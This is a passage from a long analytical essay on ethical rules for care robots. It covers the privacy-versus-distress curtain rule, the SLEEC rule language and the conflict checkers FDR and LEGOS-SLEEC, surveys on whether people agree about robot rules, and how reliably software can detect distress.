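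The rule is also inconsistent with another of their examples. When dressing the user, the robot must close the curtains unless the home is on the third floor or above, presumably because nobody can see in from the street. The rule about opening them has no such exception. In a fourth-floor flat, the robot could dress a woman with the curtains open, but if they were closed, it would not open them until she was dressed. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing them.

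### A robe or a light switch

A good carer would probably put a robe around the distressed, undressed woman's shoulders and then open the curtains, which grants her request without exposing her to the street. After dark, the carer might switch off the lights first. She would also ask why the woman wanted the curtains open, since someone who feels shut in needs a different response from someone who wants to see whether her daughter's car has arrived.

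The robot could do much of this with the equipment it already has, since it handles clothes and can control the lights. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further exception for opening the curtains at night if the lights are off. This is close to the lighting solution, but the robot would only check whether the lights are off, when it could turn them off itself.

The robot lacks these options because the stakeholders started with one capability, control of the curtains, and asked when the robot should use it. Each defeater then switched the answer between "open" and "keep closed". The procedure allows them to write "offer a robe, then open the curtains", but does not prompt them to look for such an option. They may therefore accept a loss of privacy to relieve distress when a robe would have made that loss unnecessary.

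One remedy is to require a search for alternatives before anyone ranks the principles. For the curtain rule, the stakeholders might write that the robot must offer a robe and open the curtains once the user is covered. They would still have to decide what the robot should do if she declines the robe. They would also have to recheck the rule, because a robot arm reaching towards a frightened person could hurt her or frighten her more.

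Another remedy is to let the robot search for alternatives when the conflict arises. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of …* (2025) outlines how an agent might do this. The agent recognises that the conflict is new, identifies its type, and considers a wider range of facts. It then proposes several courses of action, chooses one, and monitors whether it has resolved the conflict. A robot built this way might come up with the robe without a specific rule. It might also come up with something worse, and an inspector would find the robot harder to check because no one could read its response in advance. For intimate care, a short list of alternatives that carers have already reviewed seems safer.

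### What proxies and exceptions miss

Townsend and colleagues accept that a proxy captures only part of a principle, but a proxy can also fail completely in a situation its designers did not anticipate. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home robot that must call emergency support when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent. The designers used assent to protect people from unwanted interference, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot is not allowed to call for help. The corrected rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent, which means that the robot must also be able to check whether the person is responsive.

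Because the list of defeaters is never complete, Townsend and colleagues recommend continuing until further work would not increase anyone's confidence in the rule. This is a sensible stopping point, but the group's confidence depends on who takes part, and a group without a wheelchair user may become confident too early.

Later work has not solved the problem. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, apply the approach to a user who refuses medication, and again warn that it cannot guarantee the stakeholders have found every defeater. Calinescu and colleagues (2026) still list formal stopping criteria as something researchers need to develop.

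More discussion may not produce agreement either. Townsend and colleagues value consultation because it makes the resulting rules legitimate, but they accept that it can expose deeper disagreements than expected. Calinescu and colleagues accept that such disagreement may lead developers to cancel the robot.

### Judgement and the floor

Some critics would object to deriving rules from principles at all, because good care depends on judging the particular case. A carer who knows that Mrs Jones panics in closed rooms will treat her request differently from the same request made by her neighbour. Philosophers called particularists argue more generally that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, so no finite set of principles can replace judgement. Townsend and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, and write that applying a principle always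 involves judgement. In their method, however, people exercise most of that judgement before the robot has met the user.

The usual reply is that rules secure a minimum standard of treatment and human carers provide the rest. Townsend and colleagues similarly describe their privacy rules as capturing what privacy minimally requires in a given context. A minimum standard is worth having because human carers under pressure sometimes forget to close the curtains or ask permission, and a robot that follows its rules will do both every time.

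This reply works well for acts that are right in nearly every case, such as asking before touching someone or telling users that the robot tries to read their emotions. It works less well for the curtain rule, which settles a conflict between two things the user may care about. The last defeater removes privacy protection when the user is undressed and highly distressed, which is when she most needs it. A better minimum rule would be that the robot never exposes an undressed person to view without first offering cover. Beyond that, the robot could call a human.

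Another risk is that care homes will treat these minimum rules as the whole standard, because it is easier to show an inspector that a robot followed the rules than that anyone used good judgement. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which turns rules of this kind into formal logic, leaves the ethical questions to the elicitation stage but still calls for an ethical review of the entire system. Reviewers could then notice that residents dread being dressed by the robot even though it obeys every rule.

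### Other ways to arrive at a rule

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, start from cases. Ethicists use their program, GenEth, to describe particular dilemmas in terms of the duties at stake and to say which action is right. The program then uses inductive logic programming, which finds general rules consistent with a set of examples, to infer a principle that fits all the verdicts. The principle is no more specific than it needs to be, so a robot can apply it to cases that the ethicists never considered. In a test of 140 questions, ethicists agreed with the program's answer on 123, or about 88 per cent. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe the approach in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

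This approach handles exceptions better than a chain of "unless" clauses, because the principle weighs several duties together and nobody has to foresee each combination. It still might not come up with the robe, because the robot chooses from a fixed set of actions and the principle only helps it decide which is preferable. Ethicists' agreement is evidence that the principle reflects ethicists' views, which may differ from those of an 85-year-old who needs help with her buttons. Townsend and colleagues' method allows people like her to take part, although their example does not show any of them doing so.

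In care-centred value-sensitive design, which the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed, designers study how people carry out a particular care task and which values it serves, and they let this shape the robot from the start. For dressing, they might notice that an experienced carer keeps part of the body covered throughout. A robot designed to work in the same way would seldom leave a user fully undressed, so the curtain conflict would rarely arise. Avoiding most such conflicts through design is better than writing exceptions for a robot whose working method is already settled. However, an inspector still needs a rule to check the design against.

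This kind of fieldwork is slow and small in scale. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) reports on work with seven caregivers, all women, in a senior living community in the American Midwest. The researchers followed caregivers through their shifts, interviewed five of them and asked those five to sketch a robot that would help with their work. They asked each resident for permission before watching any care, and waited outside the room if the resident declined. They concluded that robots should fit into caregivers' workflows, adapt to residents' abilities and give feedback to everyone involved. These findings are useful for designing a robot, but they are not yet rules that specify a trigger and a response.

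### Whether people agree about the rules

All of these methods need some agreement about how a robot should behave. Anderson and colleagues argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how humans should treat one another. Vanderelst and Willems used an online survey, published in 2020, to test how far people agree. They set themselves the problem a developer would face, which is to find rules that nearly everyone accepts.

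The survey described Annie, a patient who refuses to take her medicine. Respondents read eight versions of her story, in which the condition she would develop without the medicine ranged from very mild to severely disabling. For each version, they chose which of twelve robot actions were permissible. Six actions affected her privacy, such as recording her refusal or telling her doctor, and six affected her autonomy, from repeating the request to physically restraining her. Vanderelst and Willems analysed answers from 223 people in the United States, after excluding respondents who failed attention checks or had unsuitable IP addresses.

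Respondents also ranked the actions by how seriously they violated privacy or autonomy. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement between their rankings was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. When they judged what was permissible, agreement exceeded 75 per cent for about half of the combinations of action and condition. Agreement of 75 per cent is modest, because the minimum on a yes-or-no question is 50 per cent and one person in four would still oppose the rule.

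Vanderelst and Willems nevertheless extracted five rules:

- The robot should always repeat the request to take the medicine.
- It should never restrain the patient.
- It should always take some action if the patient would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia.
- If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform a doctor or a trusted person.
- If the condition is less severe, it should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

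People disagreed most about which restrictions of autonomy were acceptable when the illness was severe, and about whether the robot could report a refusal when the illness was mild. Designers can therefore use a survey to set the outer limits of a robot's behaviour, but it leaves open many of the conflicts they most want resolved.

The sample was also a poor match for the people who would live with the robot. The median age was 34, and few respondents worked in health care. Vanderelst and Willems suspect that the vague scenario increased disagreement because each respondent had to imagine the robot. They expect more agreement about a real robot in a specific setting, but they have not shown this. Even unanimous answers would not prove a rule right, since healthy adults could all agree on something that humiliates a patient.

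The finding on restraint exposes a problem in the medication rules that Townsend, Parnell and colleagues wrote five years later. If the user refuses a critical medicine and the need is urgent, the robot must administer it and call support within one minute. They do not explain how the robot could do this without force. The rule also does not require the robot to check whether the user has the mental capacity to refuse, although in England an adult with capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment. For a non-critical medicine such as a vitamin, the robot accepts each refusal and calls support after the tenth.

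Townsend, Parnell and colleagues insist that humans make the moral choice and the robot only carries it out. They ask those humans to choose rules from behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy, so any of them might turn out to be the patient. A real panel reasoning this way might have objected to the one-minute rule. But Townsend and colleagues leave consulting actual stakeholders to future work, and for this example they mainly have doctors, nurses and carers in mind.

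It is also unclear whether people want robots to follow the same standards as human carers. A resident might welcome a nurse's hand on her shoulder but object to a robot's. Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems (2023) point out in *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image?* that much work on robot ethics relies on the untested assumption that people want the same standards, and they ran a series of surveys to test it. The assumption matters for Townsend and colleagues' method, which models the robot's actions on what a moral human would do.

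There is less evidence from people who give and receive care, but it points to disagreements that a general survey would miss. Stegner and Mutlu review a study in which caregivers and care recipients preferred robots to do different tasks. In another study, older people with cognitive impairments found a home robot useful and enjoyable, while their relatives wanted to set it up and control it. In a third, professional carers worried that continuous monitoring by cameras and microphones could violate privacy and dignity. The carers' concern applies to the curtain rule, because a robot that makes an exception for distress has to watch or listen for it while the user is undressed.

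Vanderelst and Willems suggest that if people's answers vary widely, users might need to tune their robots before using them. *Machine Ethics in Care* examines a more ambitious version of this idea, in which the system acts as a "moral avatar" of its user and applies that person's values. For the curtains, a simple setting might be enough. The woman could tell the robot in advance that she does not mind being seen, or that she always wants a robe first. She would need to be able to change her mind, and if she has dementia and her daughter chose the setting, someone would have to decide whose answer counts.

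## Writing rules in a formal language and finding their conflicts

With only two rules to compare, a reader can notice that Townsend and colleagues' curtain rules are inconsistent in a fourth-floor flat. A working robot has many more rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) analyses 39 rules for ALMI, the prototype home robot that Calinescu and colleagues' meal-time rule comes from. Thirty-nine rules make 741 pairs, and some faults appear only when three rules interact or when events happen in a particular order. Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto therefore write the rules in a formal language, so that software can search for faults before anyone uses the robot.

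### The SLEEC language

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the language, which is also called SLEEC. A specification begins with a list of what the robot can do and detect. Events, such as a fall, a request to open the curtains or a call for help, happen at an instant. Sensed conditions have values that can be true or false, numbers, or levels on a scale, such as how distressed the user is.

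The rules then combine these with a few keywords. "When" introduces the trigger, "then" the response and "within" the deadline. "Unless" introduces a defeater, and "otherwise" gives a fallback for a robot that misses its deadline. One rule for a dressing robot, which its writers labelled empathetic and ethical, reads roughly as follows:

> When dressing starts and the user is underdressed, then complete dressing within 2 minutes, unless the room is below 19 degrees, then within 90 seconds, unless the room is below 17 degrees, then within 60 seconds.

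In a room at 15 degrees, both exceptions are true. In this language, the last true "unless" takes priority, so the robot has 60 seconds. If the writer had listed the exceptions in the opposite order, the robot would have 90 seconds. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) explains why the order has to be part of the rule's meaning. In some earlier formalisations, "unless" is treated as a logical "or", which produces inconsistencies once a rule has two exceptions.

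People writing rules in this language have to be exact, and sometimes have to change what they meant. The experts who tried it could not use vague times such as "in a few minutes". They also had to give every prohibition an end time, because an unlimited one would permanently disable one of the robot's capabilities. The language therefore does not allow the rule "Never restrain the patient", one of the few points on which Vanderelst and Willems found broad agreement. To guarantee this, designers would have to build a robot that has no means of restraining anyone.

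A response also cannot require two events together. In Townsend and colleagues' original curtain rule, the robot refuses an undressed user's request and explains why. The formal version requires only that it refuse within 30 seconds, so the user gets no explanation unless a programmer includes one in the refusal.

### Two ways to give the rules an exact meaning

Before software can compare rules, someone has to define precisely which behaviour each rule allows. Getir Yaman and colleagues do this in tock-CSP, a process algebra, which is a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can go through. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger and then allows only behaviour that leads to the required response.

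A program called FDR compares two rules by running their processes together and searching the possible sequences of events. The rules conflict if FDR reaches a point where nothing more can happen, or where time can pass but no other event can occur. It then prints the sequence that led there. FDR can also detect when one rule is redundant because it adds nothing to another, as "sound the alarm" adds nothing to "sound the alarm within 2 seconds". *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, the software that automates these checks.

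Feng and colleagues instead translate the rules into first-order logic, which can express statements about every event of a kind or about the existence of one. A rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request becomes:

*For every request r made while the user is dressed, there is an opening o such that time(r) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(r) + 30.*

The LEGOS-SLEEC tool looks for a history of events that makes a set of such statements all true, so it can find two further faults if people write down what they fear and what they want the robot to achieve. A rule set is insufficient if the robot could obey every rule and still do what they fear. It is over-restrictive if the robot cannot achieve its purpose while obeying every rule.

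Feng and colleagues give an example of the second fault. One rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot must therefore leave no later than 25 minutes after the fall. If its purpose includes staying with the user for at least 30 minutes, the robot cannot follow both rules and fulfill that purpose, even though the rules do not contradict each other.

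| Fault | What is wrong | Process algebra (SLEEC-TK) | Logic (LEGOS-SLEEC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules | Checks pairs of rules | Checks the whole set, but misses some indirect conflicts |
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to the others | Checks pairs of rules | Checks the whole set |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit something harmful | Not covered | Checks each harm that someone has written down |
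| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot is for | Not covered | Checks each purpose that someone has written down |

### A refusal followed by a smoke alarm

Two of Calinescu and colleagues' rules for ALMI concern calls for help:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

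Both rules look sensible, but they can conflict if a user falls, refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban's length as 4 minutes in their table of rules and 3 minutes in their text. They also write that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within 3 minutes, but that condition is too broad whether the ban lasts 3 or 4 minutes.

The correct condition is easy to derive. Suppose the user falls and refuses help at minute 0, and the ban on calling lasts B minutes. The alarm sounds at minute s, and the robot then has D minutes to call. It must call by s + D but may not call before B, so it can obey both rules only if the deadline falls after the end of the ban:

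*s + D > B*

The robot therefore cannot obey both rules when s is less than B − D. If s equals B − D, the deadline falls at the moment the ban ends. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the ban includes that moment, so the rules conflict then too.

| Ban (B) | Time to call after the alarm (D) | The rules clash if the alarm sounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes, as in the table of rules | 2 minutes | Less than 2 minutes after the refusal | Alarm at minute 1: call due by minute 3, ban until minute 4 |
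| 3 minutes, as in the text | 2 minutes | Less than 1 minute after the refusal | Alarm at 30 seconds: call due by 2 minutes 30, ban until minute 3 |
| 1 minute, after the repair | 2 minutes | Never, if the refusal comes first | Alarm at once: call due by minute 2, ban until minute 1 |

Rules that don't conflict can still be unsafe. If the ban lasts 4 minutes and an alarm sounds 2 minutes and 1 second after the refusal, the robot has one second in which to make a permitted call. A checker would report no conflict, even though the robot would have to wait almost two minutes before calling from a flat that may be on fire.

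Calinescu and colleagues repair the rules by cutting the ban to one minute. The shorter ban applies after every fall, whether or not there is a fire, so a conscious user's refusal now protects them only for that minute. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The robot could call an ambulance for a man who has slipped, is unhurt and has said no, while he is still getting to his feet.

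A narrower repair would lift the ban only when the smoke alarm sounds. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm this priority over the ban when they explain how the robot would enforce its rules while operating, but they do not include it in the revised rule. If they had, the ban could have stayed at 4 minutes. The robot could also ask the user again. The University of Toronto's *Real-world Use Cases Normative Requirements Repository*, which publishes the ALMI rules, shows that stakeholders added an event called "AskCallHelp" to resolve a conflict.

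The shorter ban also leaves a clash when the events happen in the other order. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at minute 0, and the user falls and refuses help 75 seconds later, before the robot has called. The new ban runs until 2 minutes 15 seconds, but the call is due by 2 minutes. A robot that always calls within the first minute avoids this clash, but the rules do not require it to call that early.

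Getir Yaman and colleagues' method can detect this kind of clash. In their example, a firefighting drone with a low battery must fly home within a minute. Thirteen seconds later it sounds an alarm, and another rule then forbids it to fly home for five minutes. FDR detects that after a further 47 seconds, when the minute is up, the drone has no permitted move left. ALMI's revised rules still conflict by the same definition.

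A checker can find such a conflict, but people have to decide which rule should take priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one rule requires a message to a caregiver and another blocks it. It treats the choice as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy.

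### The user who cannot answer

The original rule bans the robot from calling for help unless the user assents, which an unconscious user cannot do. A search for conflicts between pairs of rules would miss this problem because no other rule contradicts the ban. The logical method detects it as over-restrictiveness, once someone specifies that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person on the floor.

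The repaired rule applies the ban only to responsive users. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that ALMI could test for responsiveness by asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception system to check for an answer.

Under this rule, the robot correctly calls for help when a person is silent after a fall. But a confused woman who groans and tries to speak is responsive and has not assented, so the robot treats her as if she had clearly refused. Adding a separate sensed condition for actual refusal would distinguish refusal from confusion, provided the robot could tell them apart.

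The language also assumes that the value of a sensed condition is available immediately, but a person on the floor may need many seconds to answer a question. Designers have to decide what value the robot should use while it waits, because the revised rule does not specify one.

### Checking a design against the rules

Before building anything, engineers can use a model of the control software to start checking whether the robot will follow the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues use RoboChart, a notation in which engineers draw the software as states connected by arrows. A tool translates the drawing into tock-CSP, and FDR then checks whether the design can produce any sequence of events that a rule forbids.

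Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for ALMI in which the engineers had inadvertently made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. FDR caught this by producing a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the errand, and two more before it obtains the user's assent and calls for help, but the rule allows only four. An engineer could miss this in ordinary testing because the robot is late only if the user falls at the wrong moment.

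### The dressing-robot evaluation

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their method on a design for a robot that helps a physically impaired person dress at home and watches for falls. Five experts in ethics, law, psychology and engineering wrote 14 rules. Only six of these applied to the robot as designed, because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine extra capabilities. The researchers then added seven synthetic rules to test more of the language.

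The software found three conflicts and six redundancies, and the experts accepted all of them as genuine. The conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities, not because they disagreed morally. They resolved each conflict by deleting a rule. The set shrank from 21 rules to 16, although the reported deletions add up to six, which would leave 15. One deletion may have been counted under both conflicts and redundancies. The evaluation is good evidence that the software catches clerical faults in a rule set written by several people, but it provides little evidence about harder conflicts, such as the one between privacy and distress.

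The researchers then checked the design against the five rules that applied to it. They report that it satisfied four and violated one. Under the violated rule, if the robot abandons dressing, the user and the robot have two minutes to agree to try again. If they do not agree, the robot must call support, provided the user assents to such calls.

FDR's counterexample begins with a fall. Dressing then starts, the user agrees to a call for support, and the robot starts the call. The robot reads the room temperature, and then dressing is abandoned. The design requires the robot to complete the call within one minute of starting it, but the rule about abandoned dressing does not allow the robot to complete a call during its two-minute wait.

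In the process algebra, a rule that is waiting for one response blocks the other events it mentions, so that rule bans helping someone who has fallen. Few people would read it that way, and the experts who wrote it probably did not intend the ban. The check was valuable because it exposed this.

The remedy is less convincing. A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict, and the researchers list relaxing it as the solution. A person who has fallen and accepted help could then wait longer because of a rule about retrying a sleeve. The experts' rule about falls, as printed, also requires a call within one minute if the user assents, so a design with a longer deadline could break that rule. Letting a fall override the two-minute wait would be better.

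### Where the formal rules and the intentions differ

Another problem with the rule about falls is that, as printed, it does not require the robot to call anyone in an emergency. The rule requires the robot to call support within one minute, "unless" the user does not assent, "unless" there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent only when there is no emergency. But the last "unless" has no response attached, and by their definition such a defeater cancels the whole rule.

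A writer could correct this by adding "then call support within 1 minute" after the last exception. Conflict and redundancy checks would not find the mistake, because the rule is consistent and has an effect. An insufficiency check would find it if someone had written down the concern that a user might fall in an emergency and get no help.

The formal version of the curtain rule gives the robot 60 seconds to open the curtains and keeps both of Townsend and colleagues' exceptions, with "highly distressed" defined as distress above medium. But the design Getir Yaman and colleagues describe opens the curtains if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and otherwise refuses. This difference raises a question about the verification result.

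| User who asks for the curtains to be opened | What the rule requires | What the described design does |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | Open | Opens |
| Underdressed and calm | Refuse | Refuses |
| Dressed and highly distressed | Open | Refuses |
| Underdressed and highly distressed | Open | Refuses |

The design as described conflicts with the printed rule whenever the user is highly distressed, yet the researchers report that the design satisfies the rule. Either they misdescribed the design, or the check did not compare it with the rule as printed. An assessor would need the model and the exact rule file to find out which. A report that the design was "verified" is not enough evidence that it follows the printed rule, particularly when the disputed cases involve the most upset users.

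The same description allows a harm that none of the printed rules covers. After a fall, the robot decides whether to call support and then opens the curtains, apparently without checking whether the user is dressed, so people on the street could see a user who fell while half dressed. This does not break the curtain rule, which applies only when the user asks for the curtains to be opened.

### Results from nine sets of rules

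Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, including ALMI, a dressing robot, a hospital triage robot, a forest-protection drone and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules. They reviewed the rules by hand before the software analysed them. The software's analysis took less than a minute for each project.

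No rule always conflicted with the others, but there were 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency, or gaps in the rules. These add up to 68 genuine issues, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and a later paper on the tool gives 40 for the same number of rules. By the detailed count, more than half of the issues were gaps. The stakeholders' repairs are consistent with this, as 60 per cent added a rule and only 10 per cent removed one.

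The tool also flagged six concerns that the stakeholders dismissed as spurious, three of them for the dressing robot. Some of these decisions took real discussion, such as whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors that tracked their health. The tool can show that the rules permit this, but deciding whether it is a danger or a freedom worth protecting is a moral question.

All eight rule writers were co-authors of the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method. The study therefore shows that motivated specialists can use the tool, but not that a care-home manager could or that the resulting rules suit residents. The rule writers said they would have preferred to skip the manual review and use the tool directly, which would have saved them at least 10 hours.

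An early version of the tool included many irrelevant sensor values in its explanation of each conflict, which made the explanation hard to find. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) hid most of these values and added automatic completion of rules. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer then used both versions to resolve faults in the rules, and all four worked faster with the new one. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were so few participants and each used the two versions on different projects. The new version was less helpful for gaps than for conflicts. When it listed more than four rules that might be relevant to a gap, reading the list was much like searching the whole set by hand.

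### Using language models to find hidden connections

Both checking methods treat the names of events as arbitrary labels. For example, one rule might require a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another might require it to send the user a warning in the same situation. A person would recognize the conflict because a muted robot cannot deliver a warning, but the software treats muting and warning as unrelated events and reports no conflict. The dressing-robot experts had a similar problem when they used different names for the same capability.

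*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest such connections. For each pair of events or sensed conditions, the model suggests whether one implies the other, rules it out or must come before it, and gives a reason. A separate program removes suggestions that contradict each other. Stakeholders then accept or reject the rest, and LEGOS-SLEEC rechecks the rules with the accepted connections included.

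GPT-4, the model they used, correctly identified the contradiction between muting notifications and sending a warning. In early trials, however, it tended to find connections that didn't exist, and its confidence scores were unreliable. Today's models are much stronger, but the human check still matters because a false connection can create an apparent conflict or hide a real one. For example, if the model output the rule that "user is silent" implies "user assents", the checker would treat that as true.

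Feng and colleagues tried the whole process with five non-technical stakeholders, who finished in one to three rounds. That is encouraging for practical use, but people can stop finding problems while some remain. Calinescu and colleagues mention a 2025 tool that uses a language model at a later stage, to help people understand and fix the faults that SLEEC-TK finds. In both approaches, the language model makes suggestions and a formal checker does the proofs, which is sensible because the checker's reasoning is repeatable.

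### What a proof covers

A successful check proves that a model follows a rule for every sequence of events and every sensor value that the model includes. This is stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some sequences. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) describes the last step of its method as checking software design models. The built robot may still differ from its model if a motor jams, a phone line fails or a programmer changes the code by hand. Some researchers therefore also enforce the rules while the system runs. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) does this for firefighting drones.

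The proof also does not show that a rule is morally sound. If a rule required a robot to switch off its microphone whenever a user is distressed, the full set of rules could still be consistent and the robot's design could follow them exactly. LEGOS-SLEEC would flag this rule only if someone had listed ignoring a distressed person as a concern.

Finally, the proof assumes that the sensor readings are correct. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest that a robot could infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, but the model represents distress only as a level on a scale. If a terrified, undressed woman asks the robot to open the curtains and it misreads her distress as "medium", the curtain rule requires it to refuse, so refusing counts as conforming to the rule despite the misreading.

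## Detecting distress and emotional cues

SLEEC rules are written as if the robot could look up "user distressed" whenever it needs to. No instrument measures distress directly, so software has to infer it from a person's face, voice, body and words, and it is often wrong.

### From a camera image to "medium"

Software that reads facial expressions usually finds the face in the picture, levels it using the position of the eyes, then crops and resizes it. A neural network then scores several labels, typically "neutral" and six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The software outputs the label with the highest score. "Distress" is not among these labels, so the robot's designers must decide which ones count as distress. Fear and sadness are obvious candidates. Anger is less obvious, but it can also indicate distress, as when a man is furious at being undressed.

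Minor technical choices can greatly affect how accurately a model recognises emotions. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five open-source models on photographs of posed expressions. When Wang left a wider margin around each face, three of the models lost between 26 and 44 percentage points of accuracy on young adults, and two of those three stopped recognising happiness altogether.

The scores also vary from one video frame to the next. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes a user's facial expression to a chatbot. Its software averages the readings over time, discards any that are missing, corrupted or contradictory, and converts the rest into an emotion word and ranges for valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). This makes the signal steadier but could remove the cues a care robot most needs.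 Averaging can hide a brief wince, and a woman who smiles while crying may produce contradictory readings because she is upset, which the software would then discard. Only five people tried the system, so the pilot is weak evidence that its readings were accurate.

Voice software measures pitch, loudness and speed. It treats a low, quiet, slow voice as evidence of sadness, and a high, loud, fast one as evidence of fear. Skin sensors can record heart rate and sweating, which rise with arousal of any kind. Some of these measures are slow. For example, researchers often calculate heart rate variability over two minutes, but the formal version of the curtain rule gives the robot 60 seconds to act. Movement can also be evidence of distress, as when someone pulls away from the robot or guards a sore arm.

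A language model working from a transcript can label the user's words but misses cues such as a sigh before "yes". Other emotional cues remain in the text. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), users who found a conversation artificial gave one-word answers or abruptly changed the subject. A robot could detect both behaviours without a camera, but not the reason for them.

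Finally, the designers have to divide the result into levels. Suppose the software scores distress from 0 to 1 and the designers count anything above 0.7 as "high". At 0.69, the curtain rule makes the robot refuse an undressed woman's request, and at 0.71 it makes the robot obey. The score may also combine how upset she is with the software's confidence in its estimate. A score of 0.5 could mean that she is certainly a little upset, or that the software cannot distinguish whether she is calm or terrified. Those cases need different responses, but the rule treats both as "medium".

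### What counts as the right answer

To report how accurate a detector is, researchers need to know how people really felt. They ask the people themselves, ask observers, or measure bodily responses, and these methods often give conflicting results.

In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot guided 24 healthy adults aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path in a hospital. The participants walked beside it without touching, held its wrist, linked arms with it, or rested a forearm on its arm. They liked resting a forearm best, rating it 8.9 out of 10, and linking arms least, at 7.4. Yet their skin-conductance responses were larger in both of these conditions than when they walked without contact, at least when measured against a seated-rest baseline. A robot that treated this response as distress would have raised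 an alarm in both the most popular and the least popular condition.

The researchers had also planned to read the participants' faces, with cameras about three and seven metres along the path. The lighting was inconsistent, the distance to the cameras varied, and people looked down as they walked. Several programs often mislabelled the frames, so the researchers discarded the facial data.

These were easier conditions than a care robot would face. The participants had no cognitive impairment and walked in a straight line past fixed cameras. People who are unsteady on their feet have good reason to watch the floor, so better lighting would solve only part of the problem. A robot could keep its own camera turned towards the person, but Leven and colleagues chose laser scanners to measure distance because a robot that constantly faces its companion seems unnatural.

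When people can describe their feelings, their own account is the obvious standard for testing emotion recognition. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* compared software's labels with the reports of 20 people, each of whom had two conversations with an Alexa assistant. Facial analysis matched their reports 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for random guessing. It often labelled attentive people as disgusted, perhaps because they looked serious while concentrating. A language model that analysed their words matched 45 per cent of reports. It found 12 of the 14 cases of happiness but missed most cases of calm. Participants reported sadness only three times, so the study provides little evidence about detecting distress.

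Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to complete such a questionnaire, so researchers turn to observers. In *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked raters, many of them nursing researchers, to label the emotion in recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. The raters' kappa score (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement) was 0.09 at first, rose to 0.31 after a training workshop, and fell to 0.23 in the next batch.

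The raters could not settle on a label for 137 of the patients' 752 utterances, compared with 9 of 740 from healthy people. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers had excluded one rater's labels for the healthy speakers, which differed from the other raters' labels. Most of the patients' unlabelled utterances were flat and quiet, and a withdrawn, unhappy resident might speak the same way.

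Laughter was also hard to interpret because patients sometimes laughed to cover difficulty finding words. A robot that counts all laughter as joy would miss this. The experienced raters reported listening for changes from each speaker's usual pattern. A robot could do something similar after months with someone, but not when it has just arrived.

Software trained on observers' labels learns how people look or sound to others. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse this with how accurately observers infer what someone feels. A manufacturer could therefore report high accuracy for a detector that reproduces observers' mistakes. Anyone assessing the claim should ask whose judgement the manufacturer used as the standard.

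### What a face can show

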